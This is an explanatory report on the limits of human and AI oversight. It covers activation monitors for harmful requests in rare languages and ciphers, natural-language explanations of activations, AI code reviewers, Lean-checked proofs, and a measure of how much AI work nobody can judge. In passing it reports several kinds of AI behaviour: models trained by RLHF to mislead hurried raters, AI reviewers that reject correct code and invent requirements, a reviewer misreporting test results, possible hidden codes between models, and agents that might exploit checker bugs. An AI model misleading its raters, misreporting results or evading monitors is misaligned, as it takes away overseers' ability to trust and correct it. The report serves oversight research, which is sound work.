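However, the activations may only weakly indicate whether a request is harmful. In the artificial-cipher experiments, a simple classifier's AUC for separating harmful from harmless requests fell from about 0.99 in English to 0.80 in the cipher. If scores in each group were normally distributed with the same spread, and the classifier were allowed to flag 5.5% of harmless requests, it would catch about 95% of harmful requests in English and 34% in the cipher. It could catch even fewer if the developer set the threshold on English alone, since Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts in low-resource languages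 scored lower overall.

Anthropic's probe reads every layer and was trained on translated and restyled examples, so its performance may drop much less than this. The main results pool all kinds of attack, so they don't show how well the probe works in any one language or encoding.

### Carrying a monitor over to a new rule

Constitutional Classifiers need a large set of examples for each field they cover. For other rules, a developer can tell a language model what to flag. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, asked whether training a model on one such rule helps it apply another.

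They trained Qwen3 models to answer 1 or 0 to the question of whether a conversation should be blocked because it sought help with cybercrime. They then asked the models a different question, whether an AI agent had done something dangerous that its user never requested. To measure transfer, they compared the gain with that from training directly on the new task:

share recovered = (score after cybercrime training − score before) / (score after direct training − score before)

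The share was 75%. Other training tasks helped less, so the similarity of the two fields mattered. Gains from unrelated data can also be misleading. Training on film reviews improved detection of hidden reasoning by a surprising amount, partly because the original model's scores on that task were so poorly calibrated.

The training also caused two failures. In the first, which Martin and Roger call overflowing, a model applied the rule too broadly. When asked to flag only cyberattacks, it also flagged conversations about chemical harm and misinformation. In the second, a model kept applying the old rule. After training on harmful conversations, it was asked whether the user was French, and it still answered yes whenever the conversation was harmful. It had answered correctly before the training.

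Further training on ordinary instructions largely fixed both failures and only slightly weakened the monitor. About 3,000 one-token verdicts had little effect when mixed with some 800 million tokens of ordinary answers, but their benefit lasted when the model trained on them first.

A monitor that sticks to its old rules after its instructions change would be hard to notice in a language the developer doesn't read. Suppose Hausa speakers define a kind of scam missing from the English rules, and the developer adds the definition to the monitor's instructions. If the monitor keeps applying the old rules, the developer sees only a list of flagged Hausa conversations. A control question can expose this without a Hausa reader. The developer could ask the monitor whether each conversation is in Hausa and check its answers with a language-identification program.

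Martin and Roger also trained a monitor without human labels. The model reasoned about each example before labelling it, and was then trained to give the same label without reasoning first. They repeated this process five times. The resulting monitor was nearly as accurate as a model trained on correct labels. This method would suit languages without raters if the model reads them well, but if it always misread a word, it would probably give the same wrong label in every round. Their datasets differ in subject and task but not in language or encoding, so they don't test whether a monitor's skill carries over to unfamiliar writing.

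### Turning activations into English

A probe gives a single score, so it can't show how the model interpreted a Twi request. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for describing a model's activations in words.

The method uses three copies of a language model. The first processes a text, and the researchers record its activations h at one token and one layer. The second copy, the describer, receives h in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs in English. The third copy, the rebuilder, reads only those paragraphs and produces an estimate ĥ of h. The error is the average of |h − ĥ|². The rebuilder learns to reduce this error by regression, and the describer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

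The researchers score the pair by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect rebuilding gives 1. The describer and rebuilder first practised on summaries written by another Claude model, which brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. Training on the rebuilding task raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

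The describer's training objective, unlike that of Christiano's translator, doesn't require anyone who speaks both languages. A developer could give the model a request in Twi and read the English description of its activations. If the model helped with a theft, a description that mentioned stealing would mean it had probably understood the request, and one that mentioned a recipe would mean it had probably misread it. Oppong and colleagues struggled to distinguish these cases using the model's answers. The idea is plausible because models use some of the same features across languages, so a request in Twi may produce activations similar to those for the same request in English. The description also comes from the activations the model had while processing the request, whereas asking for a translation afterwards would give the model a second chance to work out the meaning.

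The method has already helped diagnose a problem caused by translation. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the answer long before the model began to write it, as if the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected, and then found, training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language.

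But the prompts in that case were in English. The researchers also applied the method to a multilingual exam, but only to find out whether the model suspected it was being tested. One description mentioned the conventions of exam questions in "Hausa/Yoruba", which identifies the kind of text without giving its meaning. The paper's main experiments do not test whether descriptions convey the meaning of foreign-language or encoded inputs. This would be fairly easy to test, since Anthropic has released trained describers and rebuilders for several open models. Researchers could encode English texts with a cipher that a model can read, then check the descriptions against the originals.

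### Accurate rebuilding and false descriptions

The training rewards descriptions that help the rebuilder, whether or not they are true. In early experiments without the practice summaries, some describers began to write garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The describer and rebuilder could also develop a private code hidden in normal sentences. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

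Even readable descriptions contain many false claims. One description, for a text about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Another, for a couplet about a rabbit, quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the text.

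The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as rebuilding improved and the FVE rose. A further experiment suggests that this is partly because a false detail can receive some reward if it is on a related subject. Deleting true claims hurt rebuilding most, but deleting a related false claim also hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. The rebuilder can still infer from the wrong chronicle's name, for example, that the text concerns Korean history. The describer is also a full language model and may infer things that the activations don't contain.

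When raters can't read the input, a typical error might be a description that correctly identifies a Faroese question as being about cooking but names the wrong vegetable. Descriptions with this kind of error would be accurate enough to tell cooking from weapons, but not to check the dose in a medical answer.

Researchers normally catch invented details by comparing the description with the input, but a rater who can't read the input can't do this. A weaker check, which doesn't require reading the input, is to see whether a claim recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, since recurring claims are more likely to be true. A developer can also edit a description and use the rebuilder to convert the change into activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description of the couplet and made related changes. When they added the resulting difference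 to the model's activations, the rhyme changed as expected about half the time. A developer could similarly change "stolen goods" to "second-hand goods" in the description of a Twi request and see whether the answer changes too.

Producing the descriptions also takes a lot of computation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the describer writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads, which rules out running it on everything a model processes. Even for a single transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token beyond about ten thousand. The tool is better suited to investigating a few suspicious exchanges. In one test, an AI auditor had to discover the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. With descriptions but no access to the model's training data, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time,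 compared with less than 3% for auditors without descriptions.

Anthropic has nevertheless made monitoring of activations a priority. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the company's interpretability team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team previously aimed to understand a network's mechanisms completely. It changed focus partly because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without reasoning in its chain of thought. This also makes a model's English reasoning less useful to raters, who might otherwise follow it when they can't read a request. Lindsey argues that as written reasoning becomes less informative, improving, evaluating and deploying monitors that inspect activations directly becomes more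 urgent.

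## Code and proofs too long for a person to check

Anthropic uses its monitors to look for a few kinds of serious harm. A developer who trains a model to write software also needs to know whether each program does everything the user asked for. Even raters who know the programming language often misjudge this, partly because they run out of time and partly because many faults are omissions.

To notice that a program lacks a check, a rater has to work out what the program should do in every case and then look for the code that handles each one. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, collected 154 attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to fix reported problems in open-source Python projects. Tests hidden from the model showed that 101 of them had failed. In 76 of these the model had left out some required behaviour, in 16 it had changed no code, and in nine it had broken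 something that used to work.

Longer programs have more parts that can affect one another. Ten parts form 45 pairs and a hundred parts form 4,950, so a rater who has read every line once may still have missed most of the ways the program could go wrong.

### Training on hurried judgements

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models on questions about long passages and on programming problems. They then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. Training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. After training, people accepted wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often on the reading questions and about 18 points more often on the programming problems.

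Although nobody had set out to train a deceptive model, the result matches what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, in which the rater overestimates the answers more and the score goes up.

To help raters check code, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to write critiques of it (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Contractors inserted bugs into programs and described them, so the researchers knew at least one bug that each critique should mention. On naturally occurring bugs, people preferred the model's critique to a human one in 63% of cases. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with it found about as many real bugs as the model did alone, and reported fewer false ones.

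The 63% figure measures which output raters preferred. As with any rating done in a hurry, an invented bug can win a comparison if it sounds plausible and takes too long to check.

### Reviewers that reject correct code

Some developers let an AI judge alone decide whether code meets its requirements. AI judges do worst in languages with little text. Python has plenty, but the judges have another fault there. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 short tasks, each with one correct program and one containing a bug. The models had to judge the programs by reading them, without running any code.

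Asking a model to correct a program seems to make it more likely to find fault with correct code. When asked only for a yes or no, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs in HumanEval and 35.9% of those in MBPP, two collections of programming tasks. When it also had to explain each rejection and correct the program, it rejected 73.2% and 87.9%. On MBPP, its wrong rejections rose from 184 to 451, while its wrong acceptances fell from 19 to almost none.

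The model's explanations were often unreliable. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations it gave for rejecting correct programs. In 48%, the model claimed that the logic was faulty, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. In another 14%, it added a requirement that wasn't in the task. A rater who reads only the explanation would find it hard to tell these false objections from reports of real bugs.

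The five models date from 2024 and 2025. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested newer ones as reviewers of short Python functions written by Claude Haiku 4.5, which had seen some of the tests for each function. Dong counted a function as correct if it passed all its tests, and as defective if it passed the tests Haiku had seen but failed others. The newer models reviewed 110 defective functions and 150 correct ones several times each, and Dong counted a function as flagged if any review called for blocking it.

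| Reviewer | Defective functions flagged | Correct functions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, 8 readings | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 4 readings | 32.7% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 8 readings | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Three model families, 20 readings | 48.2% | 36.0% |

A single reading by GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 10.7% of the defective functions. If every defect were equally easy to spot and the readings were independent, eight readings would flag

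1 − (1 − 0.107)⁸ ≈ 60%

The actual figure was half that, so repeated readings tend to find the same defects again. The eighth reading still added about two points.

False alarms matter more in practice than the table suggests, because most functions are correct. Haiku produced 910 correct functions and 110 defective ones. At GPT-5.6 Terra's rates, a review of all of them would flag about 33 defective functions and 146 correct ones, so fewer than one in five flagged functions would be defective.

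Small changes to the setup can greatly change how often a model flags code. Adding one sentence that told GPT-5.6 Terra to look for what the visible tests don't cover raised the share of defective functions it flagged by 30.9 percentage points and the share of correct ones by 20.7. Claude Sonnet 4.6's low figures come largely from how it graded its findings. When Dong also counted minor objections, it flagged 59.1% of the defective functions and 34.0% of the correct ones. On scientific code, GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 68.7% of correct programs when the task description covered a whole research problem, and 36.0% of the same programs when the description covered only the step each program carried out.

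Models from three families never flagged 57 of the 110 defective functions. Length can't explain these misses, since the typical task had 41 words of description and six lines of code. In 44 of the 57 cases, two AI raters agreed that the description didn't specify what the hidden tests expected. A description might ask for the largest number in a list without saying what to return if the list is empty, so a reviewer couldn't tell from it which answer the tests expect. Incomplete descriptions are only a tentative explanation, because Dong classified the cases after seeing the results, no human rated them, and one of the raters was the AI agent that had run the study.

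### Adding a second model

A different model might find faults that the first one repeatedly misses. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written work, including code and tutorials. Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the work (Claude Opus 4.6, according to Song's logs) together found 42.7% of the errors. One of those reviews and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

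The two models found somewhat different errors. Song reports that, of the errors at least one review found, both reviews found 41.2% when they came from the two models and 52.2% when they came from the same model. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so much of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. A smaller model from another company was no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

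Problems with Song's records also weaken the comparison. One set of reviews by the original model had to be left out because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the result files. That model's other reviews survive only as transcribed summaries.

### Giving the reviewer something to check

Guo and colleagues gave the same reviewer different evidence. They call a disputed requirement groundable if the reviewer can use an independent check to determine whether the code meets it. The check might be a test that runs the code or a program that finds certain errors without running it. For example, "Reject negative prices" is groundable if the reviewer can run the code with a negative price, but "Make the error message friendlier" has no comparable check.

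One of their cases concerns Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. A user had asked for one of its database filters to reject any value other than True or False. GPT-5.4 added a guard that rejects a value unless it is in the list (True, False). But Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the guard lets 1 through. A reviewer who doesn't know this rule will probably approve the change.

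A reviewer without that knowledge can still check the change by running a test that passes the number 1 to the filter and expects an error. The old code raises no error, so the test fails, which shows that it checks for behaviour the program lacked. The new code raises no error either, so the test fails again and the reviewer can reject the change. The choice of input is essential, because a test that used the word "yes" would also fail on the old code but pass on the new code, and a reviewer who relied on it would accept a faulty change.

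Guo and colleagues compared two kinds of evidence on 122 attempts by GPT-5.4, of which 90 were defective. Six weaker or older models reviewed the attempts, first with organised but unverified notes on the changed code, the requirements and what might be missing, and then with the results of the official hidden tests. The table shows how many defective and how many acceptable attempts each reviewer rejected.

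| Reviewer | Defective rejected, unchecked notes | Acceptable rejected, unchecked notes | Defective rejected, test results | Acceptable rejected, test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5, 32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5, 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS, 120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3, 235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

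When given unchecked notes, each reviewer rejected acceptable and defective attempts at fairly similar rates, so its verdicts carried little information. Larger models weren't consistently better. When given the test results, the smallest reviewer did better than any reviewer had with the notes.

These are best-case figures because the hidden tests also decide which attempts count as defective, so a reviewer that sees the test results only has to read them correctly. Some reviewers still misread them. In the wrong rejections that the researchers examined from a separate set of attempts, the reviewer wrote that the tests had failed when the evidence it was given showed they had passed. Guo and colleagues advise letting a program act on a clear test result without asking a small model to interpret it.

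A developer with a new request has no official tests, so Guo and colleagues also tried a system that creates its own tests. It rejects attempts that change no code or introduce errors that a program can detect. A model then writes a test, and the system keeps the test only if the old code fails it. The system accepts the attempt if the new code passes the test and rejects it if the new code fails. If there is no usable test, the 8-billion-parameter Llama judges the attempt or abstains.

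This system scored 121 attempts, rejecting 76% of the 89 defective ones and 66% of the 32 acceptable ones. The published rates imply that it accepted 19 attempts, 15 of them defective. It was wrong in 33% of its decisions, while rejecting every attempt would have been wrong in 26% of cases. Only 36 attempts were settled before the Llama reviewer had to decide, and the reviewer caused 19 of the 21 wrong rejections.

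The tests were much better at showing that code was wrong than that it was right. When the new code failed a generated test, the attempt was defective 82% of the time, but when it passed, the attempt was acceptable only 30% of the time, barely above the rate for the whole set.

Researchers often evaluate AI code reviewers without running any code. Khan, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 papers in *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* and listed the limited use of checks that run code among the field's main gaps.

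### Seventeen million lines of proof

Lean's kernel, a small program that accepts or rejects proofs, can decisively check a proof written in Lean. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as the minimum machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logic and check them. To show that 6² is even, for example, a proof can cite an earlier theorem that the square of any even number is even, then supply the number 6 and a proof that 6 is even. The kernel checks that the supplied proof establishes what the theorem requires, and that the theorem then gives the desired result. It makes checks like these throughout the proof, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it.

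On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Five days later, Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic released a shorter version in two editions, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000.

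The table shows how long a person would need to read these texts, assuming a speed of 400 lines an hour (nine seconds a line) and a working year of 2,000 hours. The last two rows give the code a person would have to read just to understand two other mathematical statements, one of them a conjecture that is still unproved.

| Text | Lines | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Original proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 17 million | 42,500 hours, about 21 working years |
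| Shorter proof, readable edition | 300,000 | 750 hours, about 19 weeks |
| Shorter proof, compact edition | 76,000 | 190 hours, about 5 weeks |
| Statement of the Hodge conjecture | over 10,000 | over 25 hours |
| Definitions for the classification of finite simple groups | 5,600 | 14 hours |

At 100 lines an hour, the original proof would take 85 years, and at 4,000 lines an hour it would still take two years. One person could get through the shorter proof, although denser text probably takes longer per line.

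People could know that the theorem is true without reading either version of the proof. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the original as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) The notice lists four conditions. Only people can check the first, that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Computers can check the other three: that the code compiles, that it proves that exact statement, and that the proof is valid.

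### What people still have to read

The formal statement is short. As Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, shows it, it amounts to this:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2

The statement makes an exception for −2(n + 1) because ζ is also zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis doesn't cover those zeros. The exception includes all of them because natural numbers in Lean start at 0. If they started at 1, the exception would miss −2 and the statement would be false.

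The same convention can make a statement wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such proofs, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because a, b and c can all be 0. The kernel would reject any attempted proof of it, but it would not warn about a mistake that made a statement true and much weaker than intended.

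A reader also has to trust every definition that the statement uses. For the Riemann hypothesis, these definitions are in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory have vetted the statement carefully. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups, is harder to check. The company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of it in October 2026, but Mathlib lacks many of the definitions it needs, so about 5,600 lines of them are in an AI-written library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most complicated definitions carefully. According to the post, the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable evidence because a wrong definition would often make the theorem false and so impossible to prove, but some mistakes would leave a different theorem that is still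 true.

A paper sometimes comes with a valid proof of something other than its main claim. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 results the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and that OpenAI never claimed it did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. A reader who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily think the proof of the conjecture had been checked.

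### Checking the checkers

To check that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis proves the right statement, the communities wrote the statement in a separate file using only Mathlib. Two independent tools then compared this statement with the theorem that Alpöge's code proves. Lean's language reference recommends this procedure for high-risk cases, including unaligned AI. It also recommends exporting the proof to a plain data file before the final check, because Lean code can run commands while it compiles and could interfere with a checker on the same machine.

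*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo. It covered five theorems, including a generalisation of the Riemann hypothesis to a wider family of functions. All 175,187 files compiled. The theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, which matters because an author could otherwise add the desired result as an axiom. Lean's kernel accepted every file, and nanoda, an independently written kernel, accepted all 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend. Six kernels accepted the compact version of the proof after five hours.

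Computers can check proofs far faster than any reader. Sutherland reports that the checker nanoda took about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and that another checker, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64. Older versions of con-leche and a related checker gave no verdict on the proof because they didn't support one kind of definition in it. They failed safely, by reporting this limitation instead of giving an unfounded verdict.

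Several kernels are useful because any one may contain a bug. In 2026, AI models became good at finding such bugs, and some people worried that an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a short spike in bugs found, but had never seen an agent try to exploit one without being asked. In response, Breitner created con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming standard set theory is sound. The Lean and Mathlib communities note that this also addresses the worry that Lean's logic itself might be flawed.

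A proof can be correct even if nobody understands it. Rubinstein has been writing an explanation for mathematicians, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The 265-page draft of 22 November derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Mathematicians can already use the result, but they will have to wait a long time to learn why the Riemann hypothesis is true.

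### Requirements that nobody can state exactly

Most of what people want from a model has no exact formal statement like Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis. The owner of a billing program wants correct invoices, no lost records and no unpleasant surprises. Part of this is easy to state exactly, such as that the items on an invoice must add up to its total, and a program can check that on every invoice. "No unpleasant surprises" has no exact statement, and the owner may recognise a surprise only after it has happened.

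Exact checks find only the kinds of error they were written to find. In another part of Dong's study, GPT-5.6 Terra reviewed reports of scientific results, and an automatic check compared every number in each report with its source. The automatic check caught all 49 reports in which the numbers disagreed, but none of the 25 in which Dong had put the same wrong number in the results file, the log and the report. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the result from the code. It also flagged 12 of 74 reports that were meant to be correct, but eight of those 12 contained real errors that Dong had introduced by accident.

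A developer could try to write a complete specification of the billing program and have a model prove that the program meets it. But someone would have to read the specification, which could run to thousands of lines, and its definitions would not be backed by a century of agreed mathematics. It's unclear what a specification for honesty, good advice or a refusal in the right tone would contain. Developers collect preference data for these because people can often recognise a good answer without being able to define one.

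A rater's time may therefore be better spent on the requirements than on the code. At 400 lines an hour, a rater can read about 67 lines in ten minutes, which is too few for most programs but enough for a list of requirements and the inputs used to test each one. The rater would still have to notice any important input missing from the list, such as the number 1 in the Django case.

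## How fast the unreadable share is growing

Models keep taking on work that raters struggle to judge, while people get better tools for judging it. Nobody appears to have published a single figure that compares the two trends. AI companies report how much work their agents do, and researchers test models on rare languages or on judging difficult answers, but these results are on different scales.

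### A measure that a developer could compute

One suitable measure is the share of a model's competent work that no available rater can judge. It leaves out incompetent work, so the share doesn't grow just because a model produces nonsense in more languages.

A developer would start with a random sample of tasks from real use. For each task, let w be the hours a skilled person would need, let c be 1 if the model did the task competently and 0 if not, and let j be 1 if an available rater can judge the answer and 0 if not. Then

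Q = Σ w·c, J = Σ w·c·j, unreadable share = 1 − J/Q

The unreadable share is the fraction of competent work that no one can judge. It rises whenever the total amount of competent work grows faster than the amount someone can judge, so it can rise even while raters improve.

The developer could estimate w for code using a method from the research group Epoch AI. Three AI models each read a code change's title, description and line counts, plus a sample of the changed code, and estimate how many hours a person would have needed. The final estimate is the median of the three. If the models overestimate every task by the same factor, the unreadable share does not change.

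To estimate j, the developer can give raters pairs of answers where the better one is already known. If raters can judge a share q of the pairs and guess on the rest, they choose correctly with probability

a = q + (1 − q)/2, so q = 2a − 1

Raters who are right 70% of the time can therefore judge about 40% of the pairs. If raters are right less than half the time, something is misleading them, and q should be set to zero.

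The hardest part is c, because someone has to establish that an answer is competent when the usual raters can't. For an audit, the developer could use Cotra's sandwiching experiment to measure c by hiring Faroese speakers who don't normally rate answers, decoding ciphered replies, and giving engineers weeks with a program instead of minutes.

The table shows an invented sample of 1,000 tasks.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Human hours per task | Competent answers | Competent answers a rater can judge |
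|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions in languages with raters | 900 | 0.25 | 95% | 95% |
| Short questions in languages without raters | 20 | 0.25 | 80% | 0% |
| Long programs | 80 | 5 | 50% | 40% |

The unreadable share is 9% if every task counts equally and 32% if tasks are weighted by hours. Long programs account for nearly all of the difference. Rare languages contribute almost nothing to the total when tasks are weighted by hours, so a developer should also publish the share for each kind of task. Only 20 tasks are in languages without raters, so the developer would need to sample more of them and reduce their weight accordingly.

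The auditors will also be unable to judge whether some work is competent. With another 100 hours of such work in the sample, the unreadable share would be 32% if none of it were competent and 45% if all of it were. A developer could publish both bounds. To measure growth, it would have to repeat the audit with similar raters and the same time limits, and report the raters' results with AI help separately.

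### Languages learned from examples

Models have encountered far more languages than developers have raters for. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (Zhang, Aycock and Miyao, 2026) tested whether three models could name a language from 16 sentences with English translations. Across 195 languages, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was right 80% of the time, Gemma 4 66% and Qwen3.6 59%. GPT-5.6 Luna's score corresponds to about 156 languages, while Anthropic's published refusal tests for Fable 5.1 cover seven. Naming a language is much easier than answering questions in it, so these figures probably overstate how many languages the models can work in.

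The main task was to work out a grammatical feature of the language, such as whether numbers come before or after nouns. In Hausa, "three months" is "watanni uku", literally "months three". GPT-5.6 Luna got 80.6% of these questions right with 16 translated sentences, and 82.6% with only the language's name. With up to 128 pairs, shuffling the translations so they no longer matched the sentences barely changed the other two models' scores. The models mostly relied on what they had already learned about the language.

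Zhang and colleagues disguised 127 of the languages with a cipher that replaced letters and accents, to find out what the models could learn from the examples alone. The models could then name almost none of the languages. Now the translations mattered, and shuffling 128 pairs lowered Gemma's score by 5.3 percentage points and Qwen's by 6.1. But the models' answers about a disguised language tended to follow the grammar of the language used in the translations. When the translations were in Japanese, where the verb comes last, Gemma put the verb last in 74% of the languages where it belongs elsewhere, compared with 15% when it had no translations. On 24 undisguised languages that no model could identify, neither Gemma nor Qwen did better than always giving the most common answer worldwide.

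Translation is a more practical test. In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) disguised ten widely used languages, including French, Hindi and Turkish, and presented them to GPT-5.1 as new ones. At most, the model received dictionary entries, three example translations and notes on grammar. An AI judge listed the errors in each translation, and one critical error meant the worst possible mark. Only 11.9% of the translations into English and 1% of those into the disguised languages avoided that mark. Bafna and colleagues reviewed a sample themselves and concluded that the output was unusable in practice.

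Gemini 3 Flash did much better with the artificial cipher, but it only had to learn a simple rule for encoding English, whereas GPT-5.1 had to learn the words and grammar of what looked like a new language.

A few examples can still give a model the gist of a text. *It's All About In-Context Learning! Teaching Extremely Low-Resource Languages to LLMs* (Li, Zhao and Scarton, 2025) tested three small open models on sorting texts in 20 low-resource languages into seven topics. Adding one similar sentence with its English translation to the prompt raised accuracy by an average of more than 22 percentage points in languages where a model had scored below 30%, and by under 7 points where it had scored higher. Knowing the topic may be enough to refuse a dangerous request, as it seemed to be for Gemma in Amharic, but not to give a careful answer.

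These studies are fairly good evidence that models don't become competent in a new language from a few examples. The unreadable share of language work therefore probably grows mainly when developers train on more text or users send more questions in rare languages. None of the studies shows how fast the share is growing, because each tested its models only once. GPT-5.1 is also well behind the current leading models, which may learn more from the same dictionary.

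### More work for each reviewer

The evidence of growth is much stronger for code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares how long AI agents run in the company's research organisation with how long its people work. Before June, the agents' total hours were lower than the humans'. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the figure for October, from OpenAI's November follow-up, was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day.

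A researcher who only checked agents' work would have had about 19 minutes for each hour of agent running time in August and 10 to 11 minutes in October. Running time is a crude measure, though, because an agent may spend hours waiting for an experiment or writing something useless.

Success rates are a better measure of competent work. According to The Rundown AI, the share of delegated tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without human intervention rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. If researchers delegated the same number of the longer tasks in both months, agents completed 2.7 times as many in October. But researchers also changed what they delegated, so part of the improvement may come from choosing more suitable tasks.

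In the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether agents had succeeded, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Some of those cases probably involved work that nobody could readily judge, which the unreadable share should count. The proportion of uncertain cases would be a useful partial measure, and OpenAI could publish it without a new study.

The September report also has no figure for how much of the agents' code people read. The closest substitute is the rate of human intervention. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. So people were following at least part of that work, but a researcher can redirect an agent without reading the code it eventually produces.

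The follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), uses lines of code changed as one measure of output. The number of lines can grow much faster than the amount of finished software. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026), a blog post, describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI use increased the number of lines by more than ten times but the number of software releases by far less. Perhaps much of the extra code isn't worth releasing, or perhaps testing and review delay it. If testing and review are the cause, the code is waiting for reviewers rather than being released unread.

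Anthropic's index also shows rapid growth. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The index relies partly on Claude's own ratings. These figures are strong evidence that Q is growing quickly inside two companies, but only weak evidence that the unreadable share is growing, because neither company reports J.

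### Judging plans for research

The ability to judge difficult answers seems to be improving more slowly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measured how well AI models predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher confidently scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's preference about 77% of the time, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

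If we treat the researcher's preference as correct, the formula for q implies that people can judge 54% of these pairs and Fable 5 can judge 20%. But these pairs are a favourable sample. Before discussion, counting judgments made with any level of confidence, researchers agreed 53% of the time, little better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, when only strongly confident judgments were counted. The proposals were in plain English and the raters worked in the field, so neither a missing decryption key nor a lack of raters who speak the language explains the disagreement. More time helped only on the minority of proposals about which someone ended up confident.

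The 19 models tested were released between about October 2025 and the summer of 2026. Only Fable 5 did better than chance, and only narrowly. This gives little sign that AI judges are improving, but a test of 92 pairs can easily miss a modest improvement. A model that guessed every time would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of such tests.

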